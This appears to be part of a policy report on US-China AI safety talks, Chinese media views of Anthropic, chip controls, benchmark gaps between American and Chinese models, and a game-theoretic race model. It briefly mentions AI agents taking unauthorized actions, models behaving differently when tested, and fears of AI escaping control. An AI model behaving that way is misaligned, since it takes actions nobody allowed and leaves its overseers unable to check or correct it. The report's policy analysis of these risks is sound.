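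By September 2026 Xiao, like Friedman, had shifted her focus from trust in general to a few dangers that both governments want to avoid. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a guest essay in Foreign Policy, she suggested that the two governments agree on which kinds of infrastructure to protect from AI-assisted attacks, draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, and appoint emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Scientists would also need places to meet without fearing that attending would make later travel harder. This time she criticized Beijing too, because it had not said publicly what it wanted from the talks and so had left Americans to shape the agenda.

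### Chip controls and trust

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of Xiao's centre, argues that American restrictions on technology make everyone less safe. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, a guest essay in the South China Morning Post, Fu (2025) asks readers to imagine a graph on which technology rises steeply while relations between the two countries fall. She writes that American companies lead in frontier models and China leads in real-world applications. She thinks that combining these strengths would be the best path to safe AI, but that years of American efforts to block China's progress have badly damaged relations.

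The August 2026 editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (China Daily, 2026) argued that the American controls are becoming less effective because ideas shared openly among programmers spread much faster than hardware. If so, Beijing has less reason to insist on relief from the controls before it discusses safety.

Chip controls have not prevented the United States and China from reaching agreements. The main controls date from October 2022, yet both countries signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and backed human control of nuclear weapons in 2024. Xiao herself points out that Biden kept tightening the controls that year. In her September 2026 essay, she asked only that governments avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington restricted China's use of rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Trump and Xi still agreed that humans should stay involved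 in military decisions.

But all these agreements were undemanding. The controls may be one reason the two governments have not tried anything that would require them to reveal more, such as inspections of each other's data centres.

### Safety as a form of containment

Containment was America's Cold War policy of limiting Soviet power, and Chinese writers use the word for American policies that seem meant to keep China weak. Chip controls fit that description fairly well. The newer charge is that safety rules could have the same effect, because whoever decides which models are dangerous can influence which companies may sell theirs.

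Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, made this charge on 30 August 2026, as officials prepared for talks. Its post, "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", begins with Dario Amodei's vision of AI curing most diseases and doubling human lifespans. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) contrasts this with Americans' anxiety about AI and with a warning from China's industry ministry that Anthropic's coding tool could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent.

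The account's writers also set terms for the talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. All the participants would have to decide together what separates real security threats from mere competition. Otherwise, the writers warned, China would be accepting "an order partly defined by American companies".

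Dong Ting (2026), another scholar at Xiao's centre, makes the charge more carefully in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, using Anthropic's Mythos as an example. The standards for classifying such a model as potentially catastrophic are mostly ones that American institutions wrote for American products, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company assessed the model alone or with help. Some institutions then get full access and others get none, a division that Dong thinks has more to do with political alliances than with safety records. Dong also calls the risks genuine, but people can use the same words to describe a real danger and to justify shutting out a competitor.

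Dong would therefore start with checks and build trust from them, reversing the order Xiao and Friedman proposed in 2025. Independent testers would run repeatable tests before a model's release, and developers would keep records of the model's actions that nobody could secretly alter. Cryptographic proofs could confirm what a model did without revealing its weights. Dong admits that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so the checks would have to be repeated.

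Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai would limit such checks. In *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), a guest essay in China Daily, she quotes Friedman's May 2026 warning about small attackers and agrees with him that trade in AI products will suffer without some trust. But she says that China cannot accept one country's test results as a world standard, or let safety checks become a pretext for auditing weights, training data or core engineering. Her limit would allow Dong's cryptographic proofs but not a close look at how a company built its model.

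Anthropic's paper *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* gives the charge some support. It describes a future in which tighter export controls have protected America's advantage and democracies set the rules for AI. Anthropic thinks engaging China on safety is most likely to succeed in that future. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that Anthropic wants China to fall behind first and discuss safety afterwards. Science and Technology Daily (2026), the newspaper of China's science ministry, attacked the paper in May.

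Researchers at Fudan University (2026) looked instead at the company's finances, noting that it called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. David Sacks, who wants America to win the race, is just as suspicious of AI companies' motives for calling for a slowdown.

Other evidence counts against the charge. Dong's essay opens with 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents, which British government testers reported in August 2026. All the agents ran on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so it is unlikely that the testers were shielding American companies. The limits on Mythos also shut out most Americans at first. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates a Chinese commentator who thinks Anthropic fears the spread of dangerous abilities rather than China in particular, because the company has also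 refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models.

China treats American AI with similar suspicion. A Chinese government database listed an alleged back door in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao describes this and the American restrictions on Chinese robots as parts of one cycle that could wreck the talks both governments say they want.

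### American answers to the charge

Thorbecke, the Bloomberg columnist, understands Beijing's suspicion, because Chinese officials have watched Washington cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls. She thinks American negotiators should look for limits both sides can accept and not expect China to adopt rules written in the United States.

Former officials and policy analysts disagree about how far safety talks should constrain China. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, who wants safety agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander reject that goal. McGuire's plan is close to what Yuyuan Tantian fears, although a deal that limited both countries would not be containment in the usual sense. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might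 Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a wider split between experts who would keep or tighten chip controls during the talks and those who think the talks require loosening them.

Kimmel accepts that China may see an ambitious treaty as covert containment, but he points out that Chinese officials use the language of safety for more than one purpose. When Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean AI that protects users, or AI that protects Chinese technology and the Chinese state from foreigners. In a July 2026 report, the advocacy group Human Rights in China cites research showing that China's technical standards for AI safety increasingly include political requirements (HRIC, 2026). Chinese rules therefore mix safety with other aims, as Dong says American rules do.

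Chinese analysts have raised their own version of the worry that Friedman illustrated with an artificial hip. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, they asked why anyone should trust American AI if Washington could compel access to it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* that this commentary serves Beijing's interests but also exposes a real contradiction for the United States.

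The United States could reply most convincingly by putting binding rules on its own companies first. Yuyuan Tantian has more or less asked for this, and Anthropic, one of those companies, has proposed letting the government block unsafe models. If Washington did so, Beijing would find it hard to ask less of Chinese companies, several of which publish no safety test results.

### Spreading AI instead of dominating it

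Chinese state media often say that AI should be for everyone. A July 2025 commentary on the website of the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality warned against using AI to maintain hegemony. It quoted Premier Li Qiang's offer to share Chinese experience and products, especially with the Global South. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) calls AI a shared asset of humanity and accuses American companies and politicians of smearing China's industry.

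Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, explained what China gains when other countries use its AI in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the main Communist Party newspaper (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). The interviewer had met an Ethiopian delegate in Shanghai who valued Chinese AI because it worked in Amharic, a language with more than 100 million users. Xue expects Chinese companies to build infrastructure in countries like Ethiopia and to learn from the new uses people there find for AI.

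Sharing AI therefore also helps to sell it. China Daily (2025) reported that buyers at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai placed more than 300 orders worth about 16.2 billion yuan ($2.24 billion). The White House officials who measure victory by market share want many of the same customers.

Andrew Sheng (2025) of the University of Hong Kong considers the choice from the customers' side in *Who will win the AI contest of the century?*, a South China Morning Post opinion piece. He argues that every country is in the contest, not just the United States and China. Poorer countries could leap ahead with open systems adapted to local needs and avoid depending on the dominant technology platforms, some of which may turn out to be Chinese.

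Spreading AI also makes it easier to misuse. At a Paris conference in February 2025, Fu discussed this with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who leads an international report on AI safety. Bengio feared that criminals would misuse open models but agreed that their openness makes problems easier to find. Fu worries more about closed models, which outsiders can't examine. Her point about finding flaws is good, but it doesn't address Bengio's worry about criminals.

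### Rules at the United Nations

Four days after the Washington summit of September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks with the United States an "important pathway" but said the UN should have the central role in governing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Xue supports a central role for the UN because its 193 members give it a legitimacy that no smaller group can claim. Cai thinks poorer countries should help write the rules.

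Winning a vote at the UN is easier than getting governments to comply. Fu notes that more than 140 countries supported a Chinese-led resolution in 2024 on helping countries develop their AI abilities, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. Xue says that a country that ignores a UN measure faces moral condemnation. This would hardly deter a government that thought it was about to build superintelligence. The UN could still agree on minimum standards and help poorer countries meet them, but Washington and Beijing would need their own arrangements for warnings and checks.

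China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xue says it will complement the UN. Xiao says some people in Washington see it instead as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure AI supply chains.

### Chinese writers who fear loss of control

Xue worries more about losing control of AI than about any other risk it poses, including deliberate misuse. He fears that AI could begin to improve itself without engineers, and that nobody could then know how capable it might become. He wants people to keep AI development from reaching that stage. He argues that governments can't wait for the problem to appear, because good law takes time to make and a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami".

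In May 2026, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, warned that an AI beyond human control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The researchers also argued that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to bring other countries into an effective system of rules.

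Fu thinks rivalry makes loss of control more likely. When Kissinger and Schmidt came to Beijing in 2019 to discuss AI safety, Kissinger asked for the Chinese view. Fu replied that people could keep AI under control if the two countries worked together, but that the machines were "more likely to gain the upper hand" if countries used advanced AI against each other. She retells the story in *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (Fu, 2025), published on China-US Focus, a website run by a Hong Kong foundation. Xiao has a related fear. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), she warns that a government may mistake a malfunction in the other country's AI for a deliberate attack, which could happen without superintelligence.

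These writers have an audience at home. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, draws on more than 60 mainland media pieces about four recent Western essays on advanced AI. It found that Chinese writers often summarized the essays' warnings as urgent and credible. This result may overstate the concern, because people who choose to summarize a warning are more likely to believe it.

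Other Chinese voices are more sceptical. When American AI leaders warned in September 2026 that AI might destroy humanity, China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). She thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. A China Daily opinion piece the following week, *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), responded to the American executives' call to slow down by saying the question was how to develop and govern AI effectively.

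Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative publication. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

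### No open call for China to win

None of these writers argues openly that China should win an AI race. Xiao thinks American talk of "winning" makes cooperation on safety politically difficult just when it is most needed. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, asks whether the leading powers can compete without trying to dominate each other. In July 2026, Science and Technology Daily criticized Scott Bessent for calling a Chinese lead in AI the "biggest risk" and dismissed such language as an excuse to suppress China's progress.

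These writers' silence about Chinese dominance is weak evidence about China's ambitions. The government says it opposes hegemony, so anyone who publicly demanded dominance would contradict it. State media also publish in English mainly to persuade foreigners, who would not find such a demand reassuring. Some national pride is still evident. Xue sees little reason to expect more from the United States on governing AI, and he thinks this makes China's leadership more important.

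### Who controls the newspapers

The Communist Party controls the mainland's newspapers and broadcasters, and censors remove unwelcome online posts. Scholars can recommend one approach to the talks over another, and Xiao can complain mildly about Beijing's missing agenda. But no mainland newspaper could publish an editorial accusing Xi of throwing away China's position in AI, as The New York Times accused Trump of throwing away America's.

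State media also leave a lot out. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before the Washington summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave these talks one sentence, at the end of a short report on trade negotiations.

Foreign readers can also take a Chinese article too seriously. In 2025 media around the world reported that People's Daily had rebuked Nvidia in a commentary called "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" According to Lingua Sinica, David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, studied how the piece had appeared and concluded that it was much less serious than those reports suggested. A harsh tone may not mean a harsh policy either. The Star's *China's state media turns to social media and AI* (2026) says state media have turned to livelier formats because stiff party language bored young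 people. Yuyuan Tantian's post about an "American disease" may partly reflect that change.

Hong Kong has much less room for dissent since Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020 and the city passed its own in 2024. Apple Daily, a newspaper that supported the democracy movement, closed in 2021 after police arrested its executives and froze its assets. Criticizing both superpowers together is safer than criticizing China alone. The South China Morning Post published one such piece, Alex Capri's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* Capri (2026), who teaches in Singapore, blames the two countries' technology race for much of the world's growing mistrust.

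The South China Morning Post also has a possible conflict of interest. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, agreed in 2015 to buy the newspaper for HK$2.06 billion ($266 million), and Macau Daily Times reported fears at the time that the paper would soften its coverage of China. Alibaba later denied a report that a state-owned company would take over the paper, according to Marketing-Interactive's *No change in Alibaba's ownership of SCMP*. In July 2026 the news site Perspectify still linked the paper's ownership to Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, so Alibaba very probably still owns it.

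Alibaba benefits if readers think well of open Chinese models and badly of chip controls. It is also in a dispute with Anthropic, which has accused it of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. Ownership alone does not show that Alibaba influenced Fu's or Sheng's pieces, any more than Jeff Bezos's stake in Amazon explains The Washington Post's editorials.

China Daily also uses writers from outside the mainland to support its case. Its report on the 2025 conference quoted a South China Morning Post article by Zeng Jinghan, a professor at the City University of Hong Kong. Three months later it published a guest essay by Daniel Castro, an American technology analyst. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) describes competition over capability as healthy and calls for limited cooperation on safety. Castro may sincerely hold these views, but the newspaper's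 editors chose to publish him.

### Inferring what officials think

How much a piece reveals about the government depends largely on who published it.

| Who is speaking | Example | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| A leader or ministry | Guo on the role of the UN | Official policy, often in vague terms |
| A Party journal | *Qiushi* on threats to human survival | Party editors find the idea acceptable, but policy may not have changed |
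| An account tied to state media | Yuyuan Tantian on the terms for talks | Probably a signal, and possibly a bargaining position |
| A former official or a scholar | Fu, Xiao, Dong or Cai | What well-informed people can say in public and may be advising in private |
| A Hong Kong academic | Sheng on the global contest | The writer's own view, within limits that the law has narrowed |

Bloomberg says officials often use Yuyuan Tantian to signal their thinking. But the conditions Yuyuan Tantian published in August 2026 were probably a starting point for negotiation, because the two governments discussed AI in New York three weeks later.

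AI Safety in China cautions that scholars' views do not represent government policy, though they help shape the domestic debate. Fu, Xiao and Dong all belong to the same Tsinghua centre, as does Sun Chenghao, who wants Britain, France and Russia to join the promise of human control over nuclear weapons. Their views may matter a lot if the government listens to that centre, but because they are colleagues, their four essays are not independent evidence of what Beijing thinks.

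Even specialists in Chinese politics are often unsure. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that outsiders did not yet know how the Party had reacted to Mythos. People who dealt with different parts of the bureaucracy gave him different accounts, and some played the model down as just another cyber problem. By the end of August, Bloomberg's sources described officials who feared that someone would use Mythos against China. The officials may have changed their minds over the summer, or the sources may have been talking to different officials.

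## Is China running the race the columns describe?

Columnists who want America to win the AI race usually assume that China is racing towards the same goal. Thiessen, for example, warns of losing to Communist China, and Altman's guest essay presents only two possible futures, one democratic and one authoritarian. In 2026 two American specialists, Colin Kahl and Kyle Chan, told large audiences that this assumption was wrong.

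### Kahl and Chan

Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden and now directs an institute for international studies at Stanford. His January 2026 guest essay in Foreign Affairs, *The Myth of the AI Race*, challenges the idea in the title of the White House's July 2025 plan, "Winning the AI Race". Kahl argues that the competition is splitting into several: over the best models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology other countries use, and over AI in robots, cars and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms sell the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology abroad and put AI into factories.

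In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre identified five races, including one to bring AI into national-security agencies and a race to the bottom. In a November podcast, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl estimated that the United States was about six months ahead at the frontier, but he thought China was much closer or already winning in almost every other race. He was most worried about AI in physical machines, where he thought China was best placed to "completely eat our lunch".

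In *Why China Isn’t Worried A.I. Will Replace Its Workers*, a New York Times podcast interview, Douthat (2026) asked Chan, a fellow at Brookings, whether the United States and China were in a race at all. Chan replied that American companies are betting on "some kind of almost machine god", whereas China is running several races at once. Chinese firms try to keep pace with the best American models, but they also work on making models smaller and cheaper, getting them to as many users as possible, and building them into products, especially robots. Chan said that some Chinese founders talk about AGI much as Americans do, but that everyday uses come first.

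Kahl could be right even if Beijing badly wanted AGI, because a country that built it first would still have to equip its factories and win foreign customers. Chan makes a claim about what China wants, so evidence of Chinese aims could prove him wrong.

Alvin Graylin, writing for Asia Society, explains the different-goals thesis with the stag hunt, a puzzle from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Graylin's version, America hunts the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares in manufacturing and health care. The comparison has an important flaw, because a lone hunter never catches the stag, but an American company might well build superintelligence without Chinese help. In that case, China would have chosen badly.

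### What China says it wants

The main evidence against Chan's argument comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's first goal in February 2025, and that September he described it as a step toward superintelligence. Such talk helps attract engineers and investors, in China as in California, but some of these companies are also building models that fit the stated goal. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites sources who say Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about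 3 trillion. A firm that only wanted cheap software for factories would have little reason to train a model that large, except perhaps to help train smaller ones.

The state's plans fit Chan's account better. A 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which sounds like a race, but it did not make AGI the goal. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to a technology whose name translators render as either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI", so it is unclear whether it meant AGI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These are targets for use, and the plan sets no date for AGI.

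Diana Choyleva, an economist who advises investors on China, takes a position between Chan's and the columnists'. She writes in *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* (Enodo Economics, 2026) that America is chasing the summit and that China "is climbing the mountain too" but has bet much more on the slopes below. Her view fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the 3-trillion-parameter models and the AI Plus targets.

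China may have chosen its modest AI aims, or a shortage of chips may have forced them on it. Chan told Douthat that Chinese firms pursue efficiency partly because they lack chips. Liang said in his 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. If the shortage explains China's modest aims, they could change when the supply improves. Choyleva reports that a state-backed firm in Shanghai has apparently begun making China's first home-grown immersion lithography machines, which can print many of the mid-range chips that widespread AI needs. Nobody has yet shown that the machines work at commercial scale.

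Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip is the best evidence that choice plays a part. Chinese companies need their own government's approval to buy it, as Graylin notes, and they had bought none by July 2026. A government that expected the race to end within a couple of years would probably have taken every chip on offer. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers. That would make sense if China wanted AI to be widely used, but also if it were preparing for a long race to AGI on its own chips.

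### The gap between the best models

The 2026 estimates of China's lag are hard to compare because some are in months and others in percentages. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that Stanford University's index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. A Chinese AI entrepreneur, 祁 (2026), gives the latest scores from Artificial Analysis in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*.

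| Date in 2026 | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2.7 percent | Stanford's AI Index, in The Next Web |
| May | About 8 months | CAISI, from nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, two with questions kept from the public |
| June | 6 percent | Bloomberg Intelligence |
| By July | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute, for open-weight models, in The Decoder |
| October | About 3 percent | China Daily |
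| December | 28 percent (47 points against 65) | Artificial Analysis, in 祁 |

The percentages are easier to misread. If an American model gets 97 of 100 questions right and a Chinese model gets 94, the Chinese model scores only about 3 percent lower but makes twice as many mistakes. On a harder test, the same two models might score 65 and 47. Artificial Analysis made its index harder in late October, and 祁 points out that one Kimi model then fell from fourth place in the world to twelfth. He thinks the new version is fairer because companies increasingly want models that can work alone on long tasks.

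The 2.7 percent American lead that Stanford reports may be even smaller in practice. The Index's 2025 edition based a similar figure on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. If the 2026 figure also comes from Arena, a 2.7 percent lead on a rating of about 1,500 is about 40 points, which means that users would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. People can judge short answers this way, but they can't easily judge whether a model could run a week-long software project. This may explain why the Stanford report, quoted by Business Today (2026), says the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

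Epoch combines many tests into one scale, on which DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out on 1 December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 that April, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from 141 to 147. The best American score rose from 130 to 150 between June 2024 and August 2025, or about 1.5 points a month, so that margin equals roughly four months of progress. Any single month's estimate of the lag is therefore rough, and only the average over several years deserves much confidence.

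Analysts must also choose which American model to compare a Chinese model with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models in jumps, so an exact match rarely exists. An analyst can use the next American model above the Chinese score, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the American scores. scaling01 prefers the line because the other two methods make the gap look too short or too long.

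A lag measured in months can also shrink because the leading models are improving faster, even if the gap in capability stays the same. In 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's scale, which Epoch converts to four months. Eight points would have been more than five months at the earlier pace of 1.5 points a month, but American models were improving faster by then.

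These comparisons all leave out unreleased models, and they don't measure how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese firms could do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get through smuggled hardware, espionage or distillation (training on another model's answers). They argue that the useful question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

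In November 2026, Z.ai missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, one person told The Business Times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months. If Chinese companies depend this much on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and they would find it harder to overtake than to follow. But Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size, so at least some of the company's progress is its own.

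### Computing power, money and factories

In the November 2025 podcast, Kahl estimated that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power was in the United States or controlled by big American cloud companies, and about 15 percent was in China. Two months later, in Foreign Affairs, he estimated the shares at roughly 70 percent for American firms and around 10 percent for Chinese firms. The American advantage is therefore between five and seven to one. He also said that China's best chips were 60 to 70 percent as good as those Nvidia made in 2022.

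Figures like these assign chips by owner or location, so they miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which matter a lot to some firms. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. National totals also don't separate the chips used to train new models from those used to answer users' questions, and that split would reveal more about a country's aims than the total.

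Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, but these figures leave out most state money and what large companies spend on their own data centres. In February 2025 Alibaba alone announced 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year, more than Stanford's figure for all of China. But Graylin puts American technology companies' commitments at over $800 billion a year, and even three Chinese firms spending like Alibaba would reach only about a fifteenth of that. Chan treats the American total as evidence of a bet on AGI. China's smaller total is weaker evidence of a different bet, because Chinese companies can't buy as many good chips, however much they want to spend.

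China leads in factory automation, but by less than the usual figures suggest. It installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin, and Stanford found that it installs nine times as many as the United States. China also has about eight times as many factory workers, so the two countries install a similar number of robots per worker. Many industrial robots also repeat a fixed set of movements and use little modern AI. Other popular measures, such as downloads, have similar problems. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads, but one engineer can download a model many times and never use it.

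### Which race-to-win claims survive

Chan's account, if broadly right, most weakens the claim that America cannot slow down even briefly because China would reach superintelligence first. A rival that has fewer chips and puts much of its effort into cheap models and robots is unlikely to do that within a few months, so American companies would have more time for testing than Thiessen or Sacks allows.

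Thiessen's other claim, that the first country to build self-improving AI will gain a lead nobody can close, is about the technology. China's lack of interest could not refute it, and might even make it more worrying for Beijing. 祁 thinks something like it may already have begun. He cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably because the company uses its own AI in research. If Chinese firms kept to the old pace, they would lose almost a year's worth of old-style progress every year. 祁 accepts that nobody has yet shown such a split, and Chinese firms can adopt the same methods. Dan Wang, for his part, doubts that reaching superintelligence first would be decisive, according to the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

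The warnings about cyberattacks hold almost entirely even if Beijing is not pursuing superintelligence. The New York Times editorial imagined a Chinese company with a model like Mythos, and a company could build one just by trying to sell good coding software. Kimi K3 had not reached that level in July. When UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, it never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models managed on about 20. But better tools would still help China's hackers. China's strategy of spreading AI widely also makes attacks by small groups more likely, because Chinese firms win users by publishing their models' weights. UK AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", in a warning quoted by The Decoder.

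The claim about weapons could still hold if China's army approves models faster than the Pentagon does. Graylin says that American military approval of a model can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of the Iran war used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and the Pentagon approves it the following January. A Chinese company matches it in July, and China's army approves the Chinese model in three months. China would have its model in service by October, three months before the United States, despite finishing it six months later. Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face shorter delays, though he gives no figures, and an army that hurries its testing may suffer for it in battle. Columnists who worry about Chinese weapons should still consider approval times as well as model rankings.

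If the contest is over whose AI the world uses, some race-to-win arguments become stronger. Krishnan's measure of victory, market share, makes more sense than Amodei and Pottinger's race to build the most powerful system. Kahl's worry that Chinese models will carry the Communist Party's values abroad becomes more serious, because it depends on how popular the models are, not on whether China is first. Chip controls would probably do less good, because they hold back the largest training runs more than the modest models that run in factories and clinics.

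### What would settle the matter

How Chinese companies divide their computing power would be much better evidence than speeches and plans, which can't settle the question because both governments have reasons to disguise what they want. Chan would look right if Alibaba or DeepSeek obtained plenty of good chips and used them mainly to serve customers, and wrong if they put most of them into ever larger training runs. Beijing's decisions on the H200 are already a small test of this kind, and a large supply of Chinese-made chips would be a better one.

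A sudden end to open releases by the leading Chinese labs, together with tighter security around their staff, would also suggest that Beijing was racing to build superintelligence. A government that thought one of its companies was close would be unlikely to let it publish the weights. One company's decision to stop would prove little, because some firms might close their models just to make more money, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. A state project that pooled chips from rival companies would be stronger evidence. The labs now compete fiercely for users, and Beijing would have little reason to stop them if it only wanted cheap AI in every factory.

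## Does racing raise the danger, or does a lead buy safety?

Even if Beijing is not racing to superintelligence, several American companies are, and people disagree about how that affects safety. The racing claim is that when developers compete to build powerful AI first, each spends less time on safety than it would if its rivals were far behind, making a disaster more likely. The lead claim is that a developer or country well ahead can slow down and test its models without losing its lead, and will do so.

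Both claims treat a close rival as bad for safety, but they lead to different remedies. People who worry about racing want less competition, while people who believe a lead improves safety want the United States further ahead. Trying to extend that lead could make everyone else hurry.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the racing claim into a small piece of game theory.

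1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

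A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, a team can easily beat a more capable rival by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another. In the table, Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the next team, and the percentages are for two teams with μ = 1.

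| Whose capability a team knows | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster | If *e* = 1 | If *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − μ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 67% | 42% |

Safety cannot exceed 1, so each formula for the chance of disaster applies only while μ is fairly small. When everyone's capability is public and μ is at least *e*, the formula becomes 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ], which gives the 42 percent.

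To see where Δ/*e* comes from, suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.6, both know it, and *e* is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.4. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. Its AI would then cause a disaster about 80 percent of the time, but the follower accepts that risk because it thinks losing is just as bad. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, the level at which the follower has nothing to gain, and that leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

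If *e* is 0.5 instead, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. Losing is then worth 0.3 to the follower (half of 0.6). The follower could win only by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, so it has no reason to try.

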